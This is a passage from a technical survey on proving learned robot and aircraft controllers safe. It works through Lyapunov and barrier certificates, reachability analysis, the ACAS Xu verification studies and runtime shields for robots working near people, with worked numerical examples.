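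The pendulum results aren't directly comparable either. According to Yang and colleagues, the earlier studies allowed the motor up to 8.15 times gravity's maximum torque on the pendulum, enough to lift it from any angle. When only the angle was measured, Yang and colleagues limited the motor to a third of gravity's maximum, which makes the task much harder.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) replaced dReal with mixed-integer programming and applied the method to a pendulum and to quadrotors in two and three dimensions. Mixed-integer programming requires equations made of straight pieces, so it can only check an approximation of the system's true motion. Yang and colleagues avoided this by extending α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation verifier from the previous section, to handle curved functions such as sines. During training, they also searched for counterexamples with a fast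 gradient method that can miss some, and they ran the rigorous check only after training.

Yang and colleagues also changed the claim to be proved. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box of states, and then certified the largest set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box. The new method requires V to decrease only at states where V is below the chosen threshold, and requires the next state to stay in the box. In their example, a point in a plane moves 10% closer to the centre at every step. The box is the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, and V is the squared distance from the centre. The old method certifies only the circle of radius 1, which has an area of 3.14. But the whole square, with an area of 4, belongs to the region of attraction, because no step from inside the square leads out of it.

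For the quadrotor, the proof succeeded only with this change. Under the old condition, the gradient search found counterexamples throughout training because the box included states from which the controller could not recover. In the lidar version, the controller can't measure the quadrotor's full state, so a second network estimates the missing quantities. The proof must also track the errors in those estimates, which brings the problem to eight dimensions.

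Yang and colleagues also found that the code behind an earlier proof for a six-dimensional aircraft model skipped part of the region it was supposed to check. After they corrected the code, the method failed on that system.

### Finding the edge of the region

An ordinary Lyapunov function may certify only a small part of the true region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes a function that marks that region's exact boundary. One version adds up the size of the robot's lean over its entire future, then uses tanh to squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1.

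For the two-neuron controller, a starting lean of 0.5 gives a total of 0.5 and a value of 0.46. A starting lean of 0.8 gives 1.12 and 0.81, and one of 0.99 gives 3.92 and 0.999. The robot never recovers from a lean of 1 or more, so the total is infinite and the value is exactly 1. The region of attraction is therefore the set of states where the value is below 1.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use this function to choose training examples. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the region they eventually found filled less than 1% of the box of training states, so random sampling would almost always have missed it. Their method draws states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarges the box as the controller learns to recover from further away. A second stage then removes the remaining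 counterexamples.

They report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. In many dimensions, volume grows much faster than width. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. The gain is still large, because the wider region covers much harder pushes.

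Work from 2026 is still on small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, in a system with three state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose design guarantees that V is positive, so the verifier has less to check. Its method can also enlarge the certified region without retraining, but the paper leaves systems with more dimensions to future work.

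### Contraction

A Lyapunov function suits a robot that should return to one posture. For a moving robot, which has to follow a changing plan, engineers can use contraction, which means that any two runs of the system get closer together over time. If one run is the plan and the other is the robot's actual motion, the robot converges to the plan.

In the lean example, leans of 0.2 and 0.4 get closer together, because both shrink at a rate proportional to their size. Leans of 0.7 and 0.8 first move apart. By the time they reach 0.55 and 0.7, the gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.15, even though both robots are recovering. A contraction metric solves this problem by measuring distance differently in different places. If each small length near x is multiplied by 1/(1 − x)², the distance between these two leans falls from 1.67 to 1.11.

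In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a metric of this kind for a quadrotor with ten state variables. They built bound propagation into the training, so the proof was finished when training ended. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region covers positions between −10 and 10 and speeds between −5 and 5 along each axis, with roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees.

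Bound propagation gives a range for every entry in a 10 × 10 matrix, and the proof has to cover every matrix within those ranges. Checking every combination of extreme entries would take more than 10³⁰ tests. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a known theorem to reduce this to 2¹⁰ (1,024) tests for each part of the region.

Their result has two gaps. They don't prove that the quadrotor stays inside the certified box, and some simulated runs left it before returning. They also place no limit on the control inputs. In the lean example, a motor without a limit could apply u = −2x at any lean, and the robot would always recover. Their proof therefore leaves out motor limits, which are one of the main reasons robots fall.

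### Why walking is harder

One common version of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot used in much recent research, has 29 joints. Describing its state takes 70 numbers: 29 joint angles, 29 joint speeds and 12 for the position, orientation and motion of its body. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the computation needed to check a whole state space grows exponentially with its dimension. The quadrotor proof needed 1,024 matrix tests for each part of the region, but the same method with 70 state variables would need about 10²¹. At a billion tests per second, each part would take more than 37,000 years.

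Some methods handle this many dimensions by proving weaker guarantees. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute bounds on a system's future states in up to 72 dimensions. These bounds cover a limited period, so they don't show that a robot would stay upright indefinitely.

Contact with the ground also makes the proof harder, because the robot's speed changes almost instantly when a foot lands, and different equations apply afterwards. If an engineer models each foot as four corners that may or may not touch the ground, two feet have 256 possible combinations of contact, not counting slips or a hand on a railing. V must not jump upwards when the robot switches from one combination to another. The contraction proof for the quadrotor assumes smooth equations, so it does not cover such impacts.

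A proof for a walking robot also has to show that, after a push, the robot returns to a repeating cycle of movements rather than to a single posture. At some points in this cycle, the robot would fall if it didn't take the next step.

The ground a robot will walk on is often unknown. Lin, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *HWC-Loco* that the simulators used for training often differ considerably from the places where robots work. Researchers usually respond by varying the simulated conditions at random. For example, *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies the friction coefficient between 0.25 and 1.75. A formal proof would have to cover every value in this range, not just those sampled in training.

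The certified quadrotor controller is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Xu and colleagues use a diffusion policy, which is also harder to bound, for the reasons given earlier.

### What humanoid researchers offer instead

Xu and colleagues believe that no existing method fully prevents a humanoid from losing its balance. Their policy is trained to avoid falls, soften those it can't avoid, and get the robot back on its feet. They recorded five human demonstrations of falling and rising, then used simulated practice to expand them into 4.5 million training examples. During this practice, they penalized the robot for hard collisions and sudden changes in force. Such penalties make damaging falls less likely but don't set a proven limit on the force of an impact.

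HWC-Loco uses one policy to follow commands, another to regain balance, and a third network to switch between them. Lin and colleagues write of guaranteeing safety across a set of possible differences between simulation and reality, but their safety requirement applies to an average over many runs, so an individual run could still end in a fall. They also describe the full problem as challenging to solve directly, and train the policies separately instead. This training aims to meet the safety requirement but doesn't prove that the policies meet it.

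A humanoid that makes an emergency stop in the middle of a fast run may fall, so the system first has to determine whether stopping is still possible. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy for the G1 humanoid and two networks that predict whether it will succeed. The robot attempts the stop only if both predictions have been favourable for five control steps in a row. Otherwise, it damps its joints to soften its fall.

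One of the two networks comes close in form to a certificate. It estimates a danger value D for each state from two signals. The signal g is positive when the robot is too low or too tilted, and l is positive while the robot is still moving. The value should satisfy

D(now) = max(g, min(l, D(next)))

Suppose a robot comes to rest in three steps, with g equal to −0.5, −0.3 and −0.6, and l positive until the last step. Working backwards gives D = −0.6 at the last step and −0.3 at the first two. The starting value shows how close the robot comes to falling before it stops, and because that value is negative, the robot stops without falling. If the network satisfied this equation exactly at every state, its negative values would prove that the robot doesn't fall before coming to rest. They wouldn't prove that it ever comes to rest, because a constant value of −0.3 also satisfies the equation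 for a robot that walks forever with g at −0.6. But the network doesn't satisfy the equation exactly, since training only reduces the average error on sampled states, and no verifier checks the other states.

In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from recorded human movements unlike its training data. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second but dropped at around 2 to 3 metres per second. When Long and colleagues tested the decision rule on states similar to those used in training, it wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.9%) and rejected about 10% of those that would have worked. On the human movements, a test that combined the two predictions wrongly approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

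They also checked their hand-set thresholds against thresholds chosen by a statistical method that bounds the rate of wrong approvals. That bound applies to simulated states like those in the calibration data, so it does not cover the physical robot.

Long and colleagues tried each of five movements 30 times on a real G1. Between one and three attempts failed for each of the three easiest movements, and 28 failed for the hardest. They had not recorded the robot's pose during these trials, so they inferred the falls from the outputs of the same two networks they were testing. This makes the hardware results weaker evidence than an independent record of the falls would be.

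## Can a learned controller be proved never to cause a collision?

A robot can avoid collisions just by staying out of certain states, unlike avoiding falls, which requires it to keep returning to upright. An engineer can prove before deployment that the robot will never collide by computing every state it can reach and checking that none is a collision, or by finding a function of the state whose value shows that no run can cross into a collision.

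### Forward reachability

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can reach from given starting states. Computing it exactly is rarely practical, so tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set doesn't touch the obstacle, no run from those starting states can hit it. If it does touch the obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the robot may never reach the states where they overlap.

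Take a rover that drives straight towards a wall. Once a second it measures its distance d from the wall in metres, and a network with a single neuron sets its speed for the next second:

v = ReLU(0.5d − 0.5)

After that second, the distance is d − v. If the rover starts more than 1 m away, each step halves the distance beyond 1 m, so the rover never gets closer than 1 m.

Suppose the rover starts between 4 and 6 m away. A simple tool uses the bounds on the distance to bound the speed, then uses both to bound the next distance. The last column shows the result when the tool handles starting distances of 4 to 5 m and 5 to 6 m separately.

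| Time | True range (m) | Computed bounds (m) | Bounds after one split (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 1 s | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 s | 1.75 to 2.25 | −0.25 to 4.25 | 0.75 to 3.25 |
| 3 s | 1.38 to 1.63 | −1.88 to 4.25 | −0.25 to 3.25 |

After two seconds the computed bounds include negative distances, which would mean a collision. The tool uses interval arithmetic, which here pairs the shortest distance with the highest speed. The errors compound from one second to the next, as they do from layer to layer in a deep network. In the first two seconds the true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by half. Splitting the starting range delays the negative distances by only one second.

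A tool that tracks how the speed depends on the distance avoids the error here, because d − v simplifies to 0.5d + 0.5. It can also prove that the rover is safe forever. If the distance is between 1 and 6 m, the next distance is between 1 and 3.5 m, so the rover never leaves the original range. For larger systems, tools often compute a fixed number of steps, which proves only that no collision happens during those steps.

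### Reachability for a 12-dimensional quadrotor

A physical robot also moves between its controller's decisions. Shen and Chou, whose method appeared in the previous section, hold each command fixed for a short time. They bound the network's output by linear bound propagation, then bound the robot's motion during that time with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval large enough to cover the polynomial's error. Both steps preserve linear relationships between quantities, which the simple tool for the rover discarded.

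They applied the method to a quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. To measure how loose the bounds were, they divided the volume of the computed set by the volume that sampled runs covered. The median ratio was 1.9 at the original time horizon and 18.6 at one five times as long. Splitting the starting set along the quadrotor's three angles reduced the longer horizon's ratio to 6.2. These medians leave out runs for which the computed set became infinitely large, which made up 42% of the total without splitting and 24% with it.

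The 72-dimensional test in the same paper involved six quadrotors, coupled as if by springs, and covered two seconds of flight. Shen and Chou do not describe a learned controller in that test, so the 12-dimensional result is better evidence about learned closed loops.

Shen and Chou also used reachable sets to plan routes around obstacles. Their planner penalizes plans whose reachable sets break a constraint but does not forbid them, so a plan is proved safe only if its penalty is zero. The planner predicts motion with a second trained network, and the guarantee applies to that network's predictions. It extends to the physical robot only if the prediction errors have a known limit and the reachable sets account for them. Shen and Chou say that long horizons and contact with objects remain difficult.

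If a controller steers by camera, the proof would also require a model of the camera. To work out which commands the controller could give in a state, the tool must account for every image the camera could produce there, including the effects of shadows and weather. An engineer could train another network to generate images from states, but the proof would then cover only the images that this network can generate.

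### Backward reachability

A tool can also work backwards from the collision to find the states that lead to it. For the rover, this takes one step. At distances below 1 m the rover doesn't move, and from 1 m or more its next distance is at least 1 m. No state outside the collision set leads into it, so the rover is safe from every starting distance, for all time.

The tool continues backwards through any earlier states that can lead to a collision, until it finds no more of them or reaches a permitted starting state. If it reaches a permitted starting state and its calculation is exact, it has found a path to a collision. If the calculation uses over-approximations, the engineer has to replay the path on the original system to see whether the collision happens.

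*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) computes exact backward sets for ReLU networks. It can stop as soon as it finds a violation, while earlier exact methods work layer by layer and give no answer until the whole calculation is finished. It can also combine a controller with a learned model of the system's motion, so that one larger ReLU network represents the closed loop.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

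So far the controller has been fixed. With Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an engineer can find out whether any controller could avoid the collision, even against the worst possible disturbance. The calculation gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest distance to the obstacle over the whole future if the controller always makes the best choice and the disturbance is always the most harmful one. For a system that moves in steps, V satisfies

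V(x) = min(distance(x), max over u of [min over w of V(next state)])

where u is the command and w the disturbance. Distance is negative inside the obstacle, so a negative V means that no controller can guarantee avoiding a collision from that state. To analyse one particular learned controller, the engineer removes the maximum over u and uses the command which that controller would give. In continuous time, the equation becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type.

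The standard way to solve it is to store V at the points of a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 values, a four-dimensional one needs 100 million, and a six-dimensional one needs 10¹², which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. The 12-dimensional quadrotor would need 10²⁴ values.

Approximate neural reachability replaces the grid with a network trained to satisfy the equation at sampled states. The network's size doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so researchers can analyze systems with too many dimensions for a grid. A network of this type computes the danger value for emergency stops by humanoids, described in the previous section.

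Using the network gives up the proof because, as with that danger value, training doesn't limit the largest error. If the network can be wrong by 0.3 m, an unsafe state whose true value is −0.1 m may appear to have 0.2 m to spare. An engineer who could prove that the error never exceeds 0.3 m could restore the guarantee by treating every state with a computed value below 0.3 m as unsafe. Such a limit has to come from a verifier or from trials, though trials give only a statistical guarantee.

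### Barrier functions

A barrier function h gives every state a number, and the boundary h = 0 separates the states the robot may enter from those it must avoid. It has to meet three conditions:

- h is at least 0 in every starting state.
- h is below 0 in every collision state.
- If h is at least 0 now, it is still at least 0 at the next step.

Together, these conditions rule out a collision at any later time. This is the invariant argument from the first section, applied to a physical system. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h doesn't have to move steadily in one direction, so the robot can move freely as long as h stays at 0 or above. In continuous time, engineers often replace the third condition with dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. Then h can fall quickly while it is large but must fall more slowly as it approaches 0.

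For a robot that approaches an obstacle in a straight line, the stopping distance gives a barrier function:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. At 2 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop.

| Distance at 2 m/s | h | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | The robot can keep its speed for another half second |
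| 2 m | 0 | Full braking stops the robot just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 | Even with full braking, the robot hits the obstacle at 1 m/s |

If the controller commands an acceleration u, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/a. Full braking, u = −a, makes this rate 0. Any gentler braking lets h fall, so at the boundary the controller must brake as hard as it can.

A network will rarely command exactly the maximum braking. The engineer can allow for this by basing h on braking of 0.8 m/s², which raises the required distance at 2 m/s to 2.5 m. For a controller that reacts continuously, the proof then requires only that the network command braking of at least 0.8 m/s² wherever d = v²/1.6. This is a property of the network alone, so the verifiers described earlier can check it. If the controller decides only at intervals, the engineer must also allow for its reaction time, as the car's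 monitor did in the first section.

With a barrier function, a verifier doesn't have to follow long runs, so errors don't compound from step to step and the guarantee has no time limit. Finding h is difficult, though, and a cautious choice excludes some safe states, such as a distance of 2.2 m at 2 m/s in this example. For systems without a simple formula, researchers train another network to serve as h, using the same kind of loop between a learner and a verifier as for Lyapunov functions. The guarantee still depends on the brakes performing as assumed. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a controller's actions at run time.

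Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, consider it too difficult in general to prove properties of a network over all its possible inputs. For a network trained by trial and error to avoid other aircraft, their team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory therefore reduced the verifier's work by narrowing the range of inputs it had to check.

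### Barrier functions for random disturbances

Wind and wheel slip are partly random, and sometimes no controller can rule out a collision completely. A stochastic barrier function B gives an upper limit on the probability instead. Its conditions are:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every collision state.
- From any other state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its value now.

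The chance of ever colliding is then at most the value of B at the start. To see why, suppose each run stops at its first collision. If a fraction q of the runs collide, B is at least 1 in those and at least 0 in the rest, so its average is at least q. But the average can't have risen above the starting value, so q is at most that value.

Suppose a learned controller steers a robot away from a wall on slippery ground. In each step the robot moves one metre away with probability 2/3 and slides one metre towards the wall with probability 1/3. If k is the distance in metres, B = (1/2)ᵏ meets all three conditions. At a distance of 3 m, for example, B is 1/8. Its expected value after one step is 2/3 × 1/16 + 1/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/8. A robot that starts 10 m from the wall therefore has at most a 1/1024 (about 0.1%) chance of ever hitting it.

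Sometimes an engineer can show only that the expected value of B rises by at most a small amount c in each step. The chance of a collision within N steps is then at most the starting value of B plus cN. With c = 0.00001, 1,000 steps add one percentage point to this limit.

The result is a probability, but it is still a formal guarantee about the model. If the assumed chance of slipping is wrong, the limit can be wrong too.

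### ACAS Xu

The best-known attempt to prove that learned controllers avoid collisions comes from aviation. Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), ACAS Xa is a drop-in replacement for TCAS II, while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also gives horizontal advisories.

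The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft equipment. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the table, and the networks needed less than three megabytes.

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.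 The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, the exact verifier described earlier, to test ten properties of these networks.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit when the intruder is far away and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
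| 3. The advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. The same when the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network gives one particular advisory throughout a given range of situations | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Out of time |
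| 8. With large vertical separation, a weak left turn is followed only by the same advisory or by "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Katz and colleagues considered the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the table, and they expected retraining to fix it. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to run fast enough, so they didn't claim its proofs were guaranteed to be sound.

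### Why these proofs did not rule out collisions

Each property concerns a single output of a network, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves after each one.

Property 3 shows how large the gap can be. It covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft flying towards each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near collision follows whatever the network advises. The proof shows that the network gives a sensible answer here, but any advisory that could have prevented the near collision had to come much earlier.

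Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that following the advisories avoids collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran tried to prove this under favourable assumptions. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

They worked backwards from near collisions. To make this practical, they changed the system so that it rounds its measurements before passing them to a network. Each network then behaves like a large table and can be checked simply by running it on the rounded values. The procedure has four steps:

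1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells.
2. Calculate exactly which states lead to a given cell one second later under a given advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep only the states where a network would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range.

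If no states remain for any cell, the rounded system is safe. If a path reaches the edge of the range, Bak and Tran replay it without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the rounding finer and try again.

Covering every permitted speed took 1,267,200 cells. The search usually found a near collision in the original system in under a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range but couldn't get clear in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. A system can reduce collisions overall and still cause new ones.

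Bak and Tran then limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the original, unrounded networks. It also covers the aircraft's positions only once a second, although two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to continuous time. When they allowed speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

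Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17 near collisions per batch. The controlled aircraft's speed never exceeded 452 feet per second in those near collisions, whereas the backward search found a same-altitude case at 882. With vertical separation shrinking, as in the case at 964, they found about seven near collisions in another 150 million simulations, all with the controlled aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower.

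An earlier closed-loop analysis used forward reachability on Horizontal CAS, a related system with smaller networks. It took 227 hours of processor time to prove safety for one fixed pair of speeds. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on a computer with 128 virtual processors. But the forward method could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilot reactions, which Bak and Tran left out.

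*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an existing proof about vertical collision avoidance that establishes which advisories are safe in each state. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses a safe advisory, so it doesn't need to follow the aircraft's motion step by step. As with a barrier function, the result has no time limit. Forward reachability struggles to cover every state from which the aircraft could still stay safe, because near the edge of that region even a small error in the bounds makes a safe advisory look unsafe.

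None of these results applies directly to the collision-avoidance systems that aircraft carry. Bak and Tran analysed networks made from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the open-source networks for horizontal and vertical avoidance as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

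## Can a checked safeguard make an unproven controller safe?

Robot policies with billions of parameters are far too large for today's verifiers, but a safeguard, or shield, removes the need to prove anything about the policy. A small program checks each action the policy proposes, and a simple fallback such as full braking takes over if the check fails. The engineer only has to prove that the check and the fallback together keep the robot safe, whatever the policy proposes.

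### One control cycle

Take a robot driving straight towards an obstacle at speed v. Its brakes slow it at rate b, it can accelerate at up to A, and the safeguard runs at least once every ε seconds. Like the car's monitor in the first section, the safeguard has to make sure, before the robot accelerates, that braking will still work at the next check. In the worst case the robot accelerates throughout the interval, covers εv + Aε²/2, and then needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances gives the condition for going on:

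distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a computer-checked proof that a robot obeying this condition never hits a stationary obstacle, even when it drives in curves.

With v = 2 m/s, b = A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the condition requires 2.41 m. Suppose the obstacle is 2.5 m away and the policy keeps proposing full acceleration.

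1. The distance exceeds 2.41 m, so the safeguard lets the robot accelerate.
2. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 2.295 m from the obstacle and moving at 2.1 m/s. At that speed the condition requires 2.635 m, so the check fails.
3. The safeguard applies full braking. The robot needs 2.205 m to stop, which leaves 9 cm.

The same reasoning applies to any number of cycles, because each check confirms that the robot can still brake in time at the next cycle, and braking is always allowed.

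If the obstacle can move at up to V, the safeguard must also allow for the distance the obstacle covers while the robot is stopping. In this example the robot may take 2.2 seconds to stop, so a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s adds 3.52 m and raises the required distance to 5.93 m. The proof then shows only that the robot is standing still before any contact, so the person can still walk into it. A stricter version in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop, but this requires assumptions about how quickly the obstacle reacts and how hard it can brake.

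### Shields from theorem proving

Justified Speculative Control, introduced in the first section, uses one monitor to check actions and a second to check the model. A tool called ModelPlex derives both from a computer-checked proof about the vehicle's motion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, every state the system visits is safe, including those it visits during training, when the learner tries actions whose effects it doesn't yet know.

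They tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states. Without the shield, it crashed from 10,492 of them and followed steadily from 72. With the shield, it never crashed, but it followed steadily from only 473 and fell too far behind from the other 12,375. Since the policy followed steadily even less often without the shield, the basic learning method probably explains much of the shielded car's failure to keep up. The proof covered only crashes, not whether the car kept up.

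In a second test, the simulator sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the model didn't allow for. With a 5% chance of this, the shielded policy crashed from five starting states and the unshielded one from 10,561. When the chance rose to 50%, the shielded policy crashed from 41. Once the second monitor detects a mismatch, the method lets the learner choose any action, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model reduced the 41 crashes to 34.

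A shield with a fixed model also has to allow for the worst conditions its model permits. Suppose a train travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 1 m/s² on level track, but a downhill slope may reduce that by up to half. The shield must allow 400 m for stopping. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s², about 222 m is enough.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that make such adjustments while the system runs. An engineer proves the shield safe for every possible bound on the unknown quantity, and the shield then uses the tightest bound that its measurements support. Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong, and the engineer sets a limit on the total probability of error. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ per training run, for example, the chance of any error in 10,000 runs is at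 most 1 in 1,000.

In the experiments below, a higher score means better performance, and scores for different tasks aren't comparable.

| Task | Score without shield | Score with fixed shield | Score with adaptive shield | Average crashes in training without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going back and forth over one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
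| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither type of shield allowed any crashes in training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed one lost. In the bridge task, the robot could not learn to cross with the fixed shield, because that shield did not use what the robot saw by the light of its lamp. Shielding added at most 15% to the computation during training.

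### Control barrier function filters

A shield that switches to full braking makes no correction until the last moment, whereas a filter based on a barrier function can correct the policy earlier and more gently. In each cycle, the filter searches for the command u closest to the policy's command that satisfies the barrier condition from the previous section, dh/dt ≥ −γh.

For the robot approaching an obstacle, with h = d − v²/(2a), the condition becomes

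u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s, a is 1 m/s², γ is 1 per second, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.3 m/s².

| Distance | h | Highest permitted u | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 m | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For a robot with several motors, the filter finds the closest permitted command by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes the sum of squared changes to the command within linear limits. Standard solvers can do this fast enough to run every cycle. Each extra obstacle adds another limit, and the limits may conflict. If the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s² and a vehicle close behind allows at most 0.2 m/s², no command satisfies both. As before, a filter that runs at intervals needs an extra margin.

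The filter's guarantee depends on h being a valid barrier function, which is hard to establish when h is a large network. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check h while the system runs, and only over the states the system could reach in the near future. Their monitor needs no access to the policy. To give the fallback enough time, the monitor must look ahead by the time needed to stop plus two observation intervals, and finish each check within one interval. A robot that takes 2.1 seconds to stop and observes its state every 0.1 seconds would need to look 2.3 seconds ahead. They demonstrated the monitor on a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

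### Robot arms near people

For a robot arm, the fallback is to brake along the planned path until the arm stands still. Before each short movement, the safeguard computes everywhere the arm could be during the movement and the braking that would follow. It also computes everywhere each part of a nearby person's body could be, assuming people move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

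*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes two simulated tests of this method, with human movements taken from motion recordings. In the test where the arm had to reach random positions, the unshielded policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts. The shielded policy caused none, and both reached the goal in about 65% of attempts. In about 10% of attempts with the shield, the person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers counted as safe.

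In the second test, the person blocked the shortest path. The unshielded policy still collided in about 25% of attempts late in training and never learned to reach the goal, while the shielded policy learned to go around the person. The shield also improved performance, possibly because collisions ended attempts early and gave the unshielded policy less chance to find the longer route.

Stopping before every possible contact wastes time when people and robots share a small space. ISO 10218-2, the international safety standard for industrial robot applications, also permits contact within limits on force, pressure or energy. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, which uses this option. SARA shield predicts whether a contact could trap part of the body against a table or another part of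 the robot, then slows the arm until its energy is below the limit for that body part and type of contact. For a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 J if the hand can move away but only 0.02 J if the arm traps it.

The study compared several safeguards using recordings of six people working at a table. The percentages show how much of its planned movement the simulated robot arm completed in the available time, compared with an arm that had no safeguard.

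| Safeguard | Movement completed | Provably safe under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone comes within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop only when a contact is possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

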